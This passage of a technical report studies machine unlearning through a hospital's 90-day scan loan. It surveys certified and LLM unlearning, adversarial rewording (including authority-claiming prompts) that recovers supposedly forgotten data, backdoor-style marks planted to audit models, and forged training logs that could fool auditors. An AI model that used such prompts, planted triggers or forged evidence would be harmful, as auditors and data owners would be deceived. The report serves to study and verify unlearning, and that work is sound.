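Differential privacy limits each record's influence during training, usually by clipping gradients and adding noise. Its definition has the same form as the one for certified unlearning, but it compares training on two datasets that differ in one record. If a model satisfies differential privacy with a small ε, the developer can meet a certificate for one record without changing the model. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this as a form of deletion, because the record's influence is zero only if ε is zero, and then the model can't learn anything. Guo and colleagues accept differential privacy as sufficient for certified removal, though stricter than necessary.

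The guarantee weakens rapidly when many records leave together. If training is (ε, δ) private for one record, Koloskova and colleagues note that for k records it is only:

(kε, k × e^(kε) × δ) private

With ε = 0.1 per record, a strong guarantee for one patient, the hospital's 10,000 scans have a combined ε of 1,000. To bring that down to 1, the developer would need ε = 0.0001 per record. By Koloskova and colleagues' formula, the variance of the noise grows at least with the square of the number of records, so its typical size would have to be at least 10,000 times as large as for one record. In their 100-category test, a differentially private model never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with a combined ε of 50.

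A developer might accept this for a handful of patients who withdraw, but it makes little sense for the whole loan. If the model would be nearly the same without any of the hospital's scans, the developer gained almost nothing by borrowing them. Retraining and sharding avoid this drawback because the model can make full use of the scans until day 90.

### Deletion requests that depend on the model

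Many proofs assume that the choice of records to delete does not depend on what the model has revealed. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, show that SISA's guarantee can fail without this assumption. In their simplest example, every record appears twice in the training data, and the developer assigns each copy at random to one of three shards. The model trained on each shard gives the right answer only for that shard's records. The models' vote is correct when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two-thirds of the records.

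Suppose people delete exactly the records that the vote gets right. The remaining records each have both copies in one shard, so the updated system gets them all wrong. Full retraining would redistribute the copies among the shards and again get about two-thirds right. The system after unlearning is therefore easy to distinguish from a retrained one, even though the developer followed the procedure correctly.

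Gupta and colleagues also carried out a practical attack on neural networks trained on three image datasets. They guessed that each picture belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, and deleted pictures from half of the shards. The models from those shards did worse than the others more often than chance would explain. Adding modest noise during training stopped the attack but slightly reduced accuracy. They also prove that differential privacy can provide a general defence by hiding the random choices made in training, but they admit that the constants in their result rarely give useful guarantees in realistic settings.

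A fixed deadline avoids most of this problem. The hospital and the developer agree on day 90 before training begins, so the deletion request can't depend on the model. But it can if the loan is renewable. A developer that renews only with the hospitals whose scans help most is choosing deletions based on the model's outputs. Requests from patients who withdraw after reading about an attack on the model also depend on those outputs.

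### Harm to people who did not ask for deletion

Even perfect retraining can expose other people's data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, explain this with a median, the middle value of a sorted list. Suppose five patients have tumours of 8, 11, 14, 19 and 23 millimetres, and a hospital publishes the median, 14. The patient with the 23-millimetre tumour asks for deletion, which leaves four values. If the hospital uses the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 11, which reveals the size of another patient's tumour.

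A median reveals one patient's exact value even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that a program can carry out privately as long as nobody withdraws. The program answers one batch of counting questions about the real records, chosen according to the approximate number of dummy records in the dataset. An attacker contributes the dummy records and withdraws them one at a time. Whenever their number has fallen far enough, the retrained program answers another batch, and by the end the attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The number of dummy records needed grows far more slowly than the dataset. The result shows that a procedure can match retraining perfectly and still fail to protect the people who remain. The task is artificial, however, and the result does not show that ordinary diagnostic models leak in this way.

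The attack depends on seeing the outputs before and after a deletion. Anyone who can compare the two may also learn about the deleted records, just as two published totals that differ by one person's value reveal that value. Clinics that installed the developer's model in the first 90 days and later receive the replacement would have both versions.

Cohen and colleagues propose a separate requirement that an observer of the updates should learn nothing about the remaining records beyond what the first output and the deleted values already reveal. An exact total meets this requirement, because anyone can work out the new total by subtracting the deleted value from the old one, but an exact median does not. The second hospital in the earlier example would have good reason to want this requirement in its own contract, since the first hospital's deletion could put the second hospital's patients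 at risk.

### From a certificate to a yes-or-no event

A usage control policy needs to know whether the developer performed the "unlearn" event by day 90. The methods differ in how directly they can answer:

| Method | Guarantee | What the developer needs | Result for 10,000 scans at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Exact | The retain set and time for another run | Works, at nearly the full cost of training |
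| SISA with random shards | Exact, if requests don't depend on the model | The retain set and checkpoints | Retrains every shard |
| SISA with a shard per provider | Exact, on the same condition | Separate shards from the start | Deletes some models and keeps the rest |
| Newton step | (ε, δ), for convex losses | The scans to be removed, and noise added during training | Worst-case limit is useless; limits from the data may work |
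| Noisy training on the retain set | (ε, δ), for any loss | The retain set | Tested on a tenth of the data; large networks can lose most of their accuracy |
| Differential privacy | (ε, δ), weakening with each record | Noise throughout training | Too weak, or too noisy to learn from the scans |

With exact methods, the event consists of ordinary actions that a log can record, such as deleting certain models or completing a training run on an approved list of files. With a certificate, the hospital must first decide how much distance from the retrained model it will accept. It could put the limits into the policy as parameters of the event:

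(developer, within(90, Efst((unlearn, {(object, model), (data, scans), (maxEpsilon, 1), (maxDelta, 0.00001)}))))

A monitor can compare two numbers with these limits, but it can't check the assumptions behind them. Gupta and colleagues recommend that anyone who advertises a deletion guarantee publish its parameters, because a company could otherwise describe a very weak guarantee as deletion. The hospital would also need to know which model the guarantee uses for comparison, since Koloskova and colleagues' certificate measures distance from a retrained model that has also gone through the noisy procedure.

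Some certificates can also change after the deadline. If new evidence shows that the starting distance in Dolgova and Stich's method was too low, the developer can recalculate ε for the same model without running the procedure again. On day 200, the developer might find that a model that met the limit of 1 on day 90 actually had an ε of 3. The contract would have to specify whether the developer has broken the rule, and whether it must unlearn the scans again after deleting them.

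## Do unlearning methods for large language models remove the data?

Most unlearning methods for large language models come with no proof that they remove the data, and recent tests suggest that they usually only make it harder to retrieve. Suppose that each of the 10,000 scans the hospital lent came with a written report, and that the developer trained a language model on the reports to draft new ones.

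### Why large models rarely get a guarantee

Retraining costs too much for most large models. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning, calls it "intractable". *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the models' size and non-convex loss.

The certificates don't help much either. The Newton step requires a convex loss, which language models don't have, and added noise does more damage in larger networks. In a language model with 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards, the noise vector would be about 390 times as long as in the 20,000-weight network that Koloskova and colleagues tested.

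Developers usually pretrain a language model on general text, then fine-tune it for a much shorter time on text for a particular purpose. If the developer fine-tuned a public model on the hospital's reports, it can go back to the public model on day 90 and repeat only the fine-tuning, without the reports. This is exact unlearning, because the public model never depended on them. The unproved methods matter when the data went into pretraining, or when the developer no longer has the other fine-tuning data.

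### How the methods work

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. Each step moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set:

w(t+1) = w(t) + η × (average gradient over a batch from the forget set)

A language model's loss on a text is −log p, where p is the probability that it gives to that text. As p approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, so there is always another step to take, and too many steps ruin the model. A variant called GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set by minimising:

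L = −L(forget) + L(retain)

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a steadier loss, known as NPO. It comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO treats the text in the forget set as the worse answer and does without a better one. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives the loss as:

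L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the text, and β is a positive constant. With β = 1, the loss starts at 1.39. It falls to 0.19 when p is a tenth of its original value and to 0.02 when p is a hundredth, so reducing p further barely lowers the loss. Under gradient ascent, every tenfold fall in p lowers the quantity being minimised by 2.3. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

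Two later methods build on NPO. SimNPO simplifies the loss, and AltPO also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers.

Other methods change activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for forget-set text in a random direction and keeps those for other text close to their original values. This makes the model process the forget-set text badly, without training it toward any particular answer.

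A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and either filter the questions or answers, or add instructions or examples to each prompt that steer the model away from the material to be forgotten. These methods require the least computation and are the easiest to undo.

### How researchers measure forgetting

*TOFU* (2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them from another source. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. Retraining a reference model is practical because researchers only need to repeat the fine-tuning on the remaining authors. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still describes TOFU as widely used.

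TOFU's main score, forget quality, measures how close the unlearned model is to the reference. It starts from a truth ratio for each question, which *RKLD* (2024) writes out in full and which amounts to:

R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(reworded correct answer)^(1/length)

The exponents keep long answers from scoring lower just because of their length. If the adjusted probabilities are 0.02 for the wrong answers and 0.2 for the correct one, R is 0.1, which suggests that the model has learned the answer. A value near 1 suggests that the model can't distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones.

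Researchers calculate R for every forget-set question in both models and compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the test's p-value. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation:

forget quality ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

Here n is the number of questions and D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The approximation fails for very small gaps, where it exceeds 1.

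A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and a test with few questions can miss large differences. With 40 questions, D can reach about 0.30 before forget quality falls below 0.05, the usual threshold for a significant result. For example, 20% of the questions could have a truth ratio below 0.5 in one model and 49% in the other, and the unlearned model would still pass. With 400 questions, D can reach only about 0.10. *TOFU* also compared models that had never seen the forget set with one another and got p-values from 0.77 to 0.99, so an unlearned model that scores in that range is doing as well as the measure can show.

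*MUSE* uses real text from news articles and the Harry Potter novels. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes the retain set for the novels, the material the model should still know after unlearning, as coming from a fan encyclopedia. The benchmark checks whether the model can still reproduce the text it was meant to forget or answer questions about it. It also checks for privacy leakage using membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. Leakage can mean that the model has forgotten too little or too much, because text to which a model assigns an unnaturally low probability also stands out. The other three criteria are how well the model keeps its remaining abilities, how well the method handles large requests, and how well it handles repeated ones.

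*MUSE* tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights. Most reduced word-for-word recall and factual knowledge to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. A newer method, *GROM* (2026), does better on leakage. It edits the weights with a single formula instead of further training, and it scored −3.80 on the news articles, on a scale where zero matches the retrained model. NPO and GradDiff scored above 100. The edit took 0.3 minutes, compared with 18 to 42 minutes for the training-based methods. A good leakage score needs some caution, because *EvoMU* (2026) points out that the membership test behind it can vary a lot between random samples of the data.

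### Asking the question differently

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good TOFU scores hold up when the questions are reworded. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, presented the work in a Microsoft Research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 3 billion weights, on all 200 authors, then applied six unlearning methods to it. NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU change the weights. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, only add material to the prompt, and they did badly even on ordinary questions once the forget set grew. The researchers therefore stress-tested only the first four, on the smallest forget set, which has 2 authors and 40 questions.

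In the stress test, a second language model reworded each question in eight styles and revised the attempts that failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1. The researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
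| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | – |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | – |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO was almost indistinguishable from the reference on forget quality, yet its recovery rate was only about 13 percentage points below that of the untreated model. Prompts that claimed special authority succeeded 82.5–90% of the time, compared with 45–70% for multiple-choice versions.

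Plain translation of the questions into seven other languages recovered much less, with only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counting as leaks. This test used a different measure, how much a response's wording overlapped with the reference answer. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese would share almost no wording with them, which might explain why both languages scored zero.

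The recovery rates probably overstate how much information the models retained. The paper's main example of a recovery is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. The study compares its rates with those of the untreated model, not a retrained reference model, so it doesn't show how often guessing alone would succeed.

The judge also made mistakes. A person who checked ten responses agreed with it on seven. In one of the other three, the judge gave 0.739 to an answer that said the author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlate closely with overlap in wording (r = 0.924), but this doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one.

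Some recoveries are hard to dismiss. For example, after AltPO, the model still stated that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, in almost exactly the words of the training data. The study therefore shows that a model can score high on forget quality and still have intact memories of the data, though the results can't establish precisely how many survived.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) used a different test, based on paraphrased questions, and found a larger effect of unlearning. For a model with 1 billion weights and 10 authors to forget, the leakage score was 90.5 before unlearning. NPO lowered it to 47.5 and SimNPO to 54.6. JensUn lowered it to zero, but a measure of how much the model retained about the other authors also fell, from 0.737 to 0.208.

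### Looking inside the model

A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the information in its weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for such information in public models that developers had treated to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

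The Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. After unlearning, some models scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of 23 models, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

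The methods hid the answers in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption in the internal calculations. In others, including those treated with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the correct answer seemed to form partway through the network before later calculations suppressed it. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons, the small units that make up the network, to their earlier state made some of the correct answers rank first again.

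This is stronger evidence than the recovery rates, because such a small change is very unlikely to have taught the models the answers. But it concerns general knowledge that appears in many documents. A single patient's report might leave a weaker trace that is easier to remove.

### Further training and lower precision

A little more training often reverses unlearning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that training on a small amount of data could do this, even when the data was only loosely related to the forgotten material. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models that had unlearned TOFU's fictitious authors through gradient ascent or NPO quickly recovered that knowledge after further training on the forget set. The paper's own method resisted relearning better but still fell short of retraining.

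Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some of these tests teach the model the material again, so a successful recovery is weak evidence of what the model held before. They also found that results varied considerably from task to task.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids most of this problem. They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that can't be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the facts they weren't retaught. Deeb and Roger also suspect that unlearning looks more robust when the facts come from a later fine-tuning stage, as TOFU's do, than when they come from pretraining.

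Another way to answer the objection is to give the same further training to a model that was never trained on the material. Lee and colleagues did this with small language models of 100 million weights, training one on equal amounts of English and Korean and a second, the reference, on English alone. They trained the first model to copy the reference's outputs until the two matched almost perfectly, then gave both the same further training in Korean. The first model learned Korean much faster than the reference.

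The Korean lessons can't explain that difference, since both models received them. The first model's weights must have kept something from its earlier training that didn't show in its outputs. Forget quality also compares outputs, so even a perfect score on any number of questions would not prove that the influence was gone.

Storing the weights less precisely, which developers often do to run a model on cheaper hardware, can also restore unlearned material. The LessWrong forum post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports a 2024 experiment in which compressing unlearned models to 4 bits per weight (16 possible values) restored a substantial fraction of the forgotten knowledge.

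Rounding is a likely explanation. For example, if the compressed model stores each weight to the nearest tenth, 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5, so an unlearning change from one to the other disappears. Methods that change the weights as little as possible, to protect the model's other abilities, would be the most vulnerable. The hospital's model could therefore pass an inspection on day 90 but fail a later one once a clinic had installed a compressed copy.

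### Distilling into a fresh model

The strongest positive result also comes from Lee and colleagues. They suppressed Korean in a teacher model using ordinary unlearning methods, then trained a student model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's outputs, a process called distillation. The student kept the teacher's English but relearned Korean far more slowly than the teacher. In some cases, it relearned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic.

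Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of replacing them:

w(student at start) = (1 − α) × w(teacher) + α × β × N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Damaging the model more made the forgotten ability harder to relearn, but the model took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of full retraining using 60–80% of the computing power.

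The results were weaker on a larger public model with 2 billion weights. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in every setting tested, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data for the repair, only 0.015% of the amount used in pretraining.

Distillation is less attractive for the hospital's loan. Its main advantage is that it needs labels for only 0.01% of the training data, so nobody has to find every Korean document. But the developer already has a list of the hospital's 10,000 reports. If it can pay for 60–80% of a retraining run and still has the retain set, it could pay somewhat more for a full run and get an exact result.

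The student's weights still depend on the reports, because it learned from a teacher trained on them. The student's slow relearning suggests that little information from the reports reached it, but Lee and colleagues measured whole abilities, not individual records, and there is no proven limit on what a student might inherit about one patient.

### Is it enough to keep the data hidden?

A developer could argue that patients are harmed only when somebody learns what their reports contain, and that reliable suppression prevents this. The argument is somewhat convincing when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users see only filtered answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what AI systems can do, recommends combining filters on inputs, outputs and actions with changes to the weights and control of the training data, because each layer of protection fails in its own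 way. Together, these layers might satisfy a duty not to disclose data, such as UK Biobank's condition that nobody can extract participant-level data from a model.

Even for that duty, suppression is much weaker once the developer hands over the weights, because the recipient can train the model further or compress it. Suppression can also reveal which data the developer tried to hide. In a student project at Stanford, Mou examined 258 models treated with four unlearning methods and could identify items from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy. An outsider might learn that a patient's report was part of the loan without seeing the report itself.

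Suppression can also damage unrelated answers. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for such damage. The unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses in up to 98.7% of the test cases, all of which the original model could answer. A clinic would want to know about such gaps before using the model to draft reports.

The hospital's contract requires the developer to delete the data, and an output filter doesn't do that because it leaves the weights unchanged. Evidence from further training suggests that methods such as NPO also leave much of the data's influence in place. The developer could later switch off the filter or sell the model to a company that doesn't know about the contract. Deleting the data would protect patients in both cases.

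Bogen and colleagues criticise unlearning research on these grounds. Deletion doesn't guarantee secrecy either, as their Spiderman example showed. A language model retrained without the hospital's reports could still reveal a patient's diagnosis if another hospital's reports in the training data included it. A hospital that wants to require deletion and prevent disclosure therefore needs a separate clause for each.

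## Can an outsider verify that a model has unlearned the data?

An outsider can get good evidence that a developer ran an agreed unlearning procedure, but cannot prove that no copy of the old model survives. This matters because the hospital's day-90 audit relies on assumption A1, that the auditor will report a violation whenever the developer has not deleted the data. The auditor can search the developer's disks for files, but checking a model requires testing its answers, examining its weights or checking how the developer produced it. The developer also has a motive to cheat because unlearning costs money and can make the model less accurate.

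### Marking scans before the loan

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes that data owners plant marks in their data before training. The hospital would choose four random pixels and a random label. In half of its scans, it would set those pixels to a fixed value and replace the correct label with the chosen one. A model trained on these scans learns to give that label whenever the mark is present. After day 90, the hospital would add the mark to new scans and send them to the model. If the model usually gives the chosen label, it still depends on the hospital's data.

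The test relies on two rates. A model trained on the marked scans gives the chosen label at rate p, and a model that never saw them gives it by chance at rate q. The hospital can estimate p by querying the model soon after training, and q by trying a different random mark. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.1. The hospital sends five marked scans and accuses the developer if at least three come back with the chosen label. The two possible errors are:

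- False accusation: α = P(at least 3 of 5 at rate 0.1) ≈ 0.9%
- Missed violation: β = P(at most 2 of 5 at rate 0.8) ≈ 5.8%

A1 requires β to be close to zero, while the limit on false accusations that a fair contract also needs applies to α.

More queries reduce both errors. Sommer and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5% of users marking half of their pictures, and found p = 95.7% and q = 7.8%. With 30 queries and α limited to 0.1%, β was about 4 in 10²⁴. That figure depends on the queries being independent trials, so it is safer to treat β as negligible than to rely on the exact value. When the server used a known defence against the marks, β rose to about 1 in 7 million. The marks lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by only half a percentage point.

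A diagnostic model might have only two labels, "tumour" and "no tumour", so q could be around 50%. Even then, if p were 95%, the hospital could send 30 scans, accuse the developer if at least 24 matched, and keep both error rates below 0.1%. A bigger problem is that the marked scans carry false diagnoses, which would train a medical model to misread any scan with a certain pattern. The developer could reasonably refuse such data.

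The calculation also compares only two cases, a model that never learned the mark and one that fully retains it. A procedure that removed the mark but left the influence of the other scans would still pass the test. Marks can also fade when a developer changes the model for legitimate reasons. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024) point out in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* that such tests become less reliable once a developer fine-tunes a model or prunes some of its weights. Sommer and colleagues assume that the developer can't recognise the hospital's queries, and they limit their claim to the one model that answers those queries. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, that a dishonest provider can keep the data's influence and still pass such tests.

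### Membership inference as evidence

Membership inference works on unaltered scans, so the hospital would not have to falsify any diagnoses. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to predict from a target model's outputs whether a record was in its training data. One of their test datasets contained hospital discharge records. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes a simpler version, which flags a record if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests that the model was trained on the record.

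Since a low loss can also mean that the scan is typical, the hospital has to know how often the test would flag a scan that the model never learned from. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish this rate for a large commercial model. For a record x, the false-positive rate is:

FPR = P(the test flags x, given a model trained on the same data without x)

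The probability covers all the models that training without x might produce, so measuring it means training several of them. Outsiders usually don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computing power.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from a single model by running the test on other records it never trained on. For example, a newspaper might use articles published after the model's training ended. But newer articles cover newer events, so the model may predict the older ones better even if it never trained on them.

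Even with perfectly matched records, a model can behave oddly on one of them. Zhang and colleagues imagine a record that happens to have a loss of 0 on half of all models trained without it, while every other record left out of training has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would have a false-positive rate of 50% for that record, but estimating the rate from the other records would give zero.

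Another approach compares a published text with versions the author could have published instead, but the comparison is unfair because publication changes the rest of the training data. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could equally have drawn Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of her novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have learned the name from reviews and fan sites.

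The hospital is in a better position than a novelist, because its scans are unpublished and it can prepare before lending them. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference if the data owner inserts something chosen at random and keeps the alternatives for comparison. For example, the hospital could draw one of 1,000 faint patterns at random and add it to the scans, leaving the diagnoses correct. After day 90, it would measure the model's loss with each of the 1,000 patterns and rank them from lowest to highest. If the model does not depend on the draw, then:

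P(the chosen pattern ranks in the top k) ≤ k/1,000

If the hospital accuses the developer only when its pattern ranks in the top 10, it will wrongly accuse at most 1% of developers who retrained without the scans. The hospital doesn't have to train any comparison models. A contract that accepts certified unlearning with ε = 1 would have to allow for a false accusation rate of up to about 2.7%.

The ranking limits false accusations but not missed violations. If the pattern ranks 500th, the developer may have removed the scans' influence, or the model may never have learned such a faint pattern. Zhang and colleagues aim to prove that a model used certain data. The hospital wants the developer to prove the opposite, and a test that finds nothing is weak evidence of that.

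### The same weights from different data

An auditor who can see the weights can look for the scans directly. Xu, Zhu and Zhou developed a method that needs no marks. It reconstructs training examples from a model's weights before and after unlearning, so that a trusted third party can compare them. In their experiments, some unlearning methods based on fine-tuning seemed to increase the influence of the examples they were supposed to remove. A recognisable scan reconstructed from the weights would be evidence almost as concrete as a file found on the developer's disk. But if the auditor can't reconstruct a scan, that may be because the reconstruction method failed rather than because the model unlearned the scan.

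*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that examining a model's weights cannot prove that it has unlearned data, because different data can produce the same weights. The paper compares training to building a Lego castle from blocks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends lent identical blocks and the builder used only one. If its owner wants it back, the builder can hand over the other block and leave the castle unchanged.

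In the one-weight model, the weight starts at 0, and training on scan A, whose correct value is 1, moves it to 0.5. Training instead on a batch of two other scans, whose correct values are 0 and 2, also moves it to 0.5, because their gradients of 0 and −2 average −1, the same as scan A's gradient. Scan B then moves the weight to 1.75 in both cases. An auditor who sees only the 1.75 cannot tell whether the developer used scan A.

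If unlearning only meant having weights that training without the scan could have produced, the developer could comply by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure, and that an outsider has to be able to check that the developer carried it out. This also applies to certified unlearning, whose guarantee holds only if the developer ran the certified algorithm. Scan A still influenced the model, because without it the weight in the actual run would have been 1.5, even if other data could also have led to 1.75.

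The developer could offer a training log as evidence. The log would contain a checkpoint for every step and the batch used to reach the next one, so the auditor could repeat any step and compare the results. Thudi and colleagues show that a developer can fake such a log, which they call forging. A developer that has kept the original log can replace each batch containing a deleted record with another batch that produces nearly the same step. The replacement can go unnoticed because the auditor has to tolerate small differences, since computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time.

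Two groups have replied that forging is much harder than it sounds. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024), Baluta and colleagues argued that the auditor should tolerate no error, and proved that existing forging methods can't meet that standard. Suliman and colleagues consider zero tolerance realistic only when the auditor has the original hardware and software. They measured ordinary rounding differences on several kinds of network and found that the errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who set the tolerance at the level of the rounding differences would catch those forgeries.

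Forging is easy in the one-weight model because the replacement batch only has to match one number. For the hospital's model, it would have to match 25 million numbers at once, using valid images with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding an exact match may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) studies a more general form of the problem and derives limits on how much data could imitate a given step.

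Forging is also harder because the hospital lent so many scans. The developer would have to replace only 50 batches to hide one scan, but roughly 151,000 of the 156,250 to hide all 10,000, because about 97% of the batches would contain at least one of the hospital's scans.

Despite these replies, Thudi and colleagues are still right that an auditor who sees only the final weights can't rule out that the developer used the scans. Their case against training logs is now much weaker, although it is still only a conjecture that better forgeries are infeasible. The hospital could make a log more convincing by choosing the random starting weights itself on day 90, so that the developer couldn't pass off an edited log of the old run as a new one. But the log would contain about 140,000 checkpoints of 100 megabytes each, or 14 terabytes, and the auditor would also need to see the other hospitals'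 scans.

### Proving the procedure with cryptography

A cryptographic proof can show that the developer ran the agreed procedure without revealing the data or the model. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a protocol based on SNARKs, short proofs that someone ran a computation correctly. In the hospital's case, it would work like this:

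1. Before training, the hospital and the developer agree on the exact training and unlearning programs.
2. The developer trains the model and publishes hashes of the model, the list of training records and an initially empty list of unlearned records. These hashes are commitments, meaning that the developer can't later change what they stand for.
3. The developer publishes a proof of training, which shows that the agreed program produced the committed model from the committed records.
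4. On day 90, the developer runs the unlearning program, moves the hospital's scans to the unlearned list and publishes new commitments. A proof of unlearning shows that it did this correctly and that the two lists have no record in common.
5. For each scan, the hospital receives a short proof that the scan is on the unlearned list. It follows that the scan is not on the training list.
6. Every later update needs a new proof that no unlearned record has returned.

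Step 3 is necessary because a developer could otherwise "unlearn" the scans from a model that never used them. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest skipping this step when the data owner trusts the original training, for example in a biomedical study that collects its data once. The hospital could also pay a trusted auditor to check the later updates.

They tested the protocol on very small models, training each on 100 records of 10 numbers:

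| Computation proved | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear model | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Removing 10 records by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Removing 10 records by subtracting their updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Removing 10 records by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a neural network with 4 hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

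Removal methods that take less computation are also less trustworthy. As we saw with the one-weight model, subtracting a scan's update does not remove the scan's influence, so a developer could produce a valid proof for a model that still depends on the scan. The contract therefore has to name an unlearning method with its own guarantee, such as retraining.

The network with 4 hidden neurons has about 50 weights, and training used each record three times. The hospital's model has 25 million weights, and retraining would use each of 90,000 scans 50 times. If proving time grows in proportion to both the number of weights and the total number of times records are used, proving the retraining would take nearly 8 billion times as long, or several hundred thousand years on the same server. This estimate shows how far the prototype was from handling a working diagnostic model, but it is not a forecast,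 because Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to optimise the proof system and later systems are much faster.

Proofs are more realistic if a fixed public network turns each scan into a list of numbers and the developer trains only a linear model on those lists. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' largest benchmark, a proof for 554 records of 6 numbers each took 13 minutes 36 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the amount of data. At that rate, a proof for 90,000 lists of 1,000 numbers each would take one server about eight months. That is too slow for a 90-day loan, but a moderate speedup would be enough.

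A developer could still produce a valid proof for forged batches, because the proof shows that the developer trained on the committed records but not why it chose them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known forging methods, one of which depends on the developer controlling how the program samples batches. If a random source outside the developer's control picks the batches, the developer can't search for one that suits the forgery.

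### Running the procedure on trusted hardware

Trusted hardware avoids most of the cost of a cryptographic proof, because the program runs normally and attestation takes the place of the proof. Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, built such a system with Intel's SGX, which protects a region of memory called an enclave from the rest of the computer. It uses SISA, the sharded training method, and works as follows:

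1. The enclave records a short fingerprint of every training record in a compact list and signs the list.
2. It trains the model one slice at a time. It stores the data and checkpoints outside the enclave, with codes that reveal any tampering.
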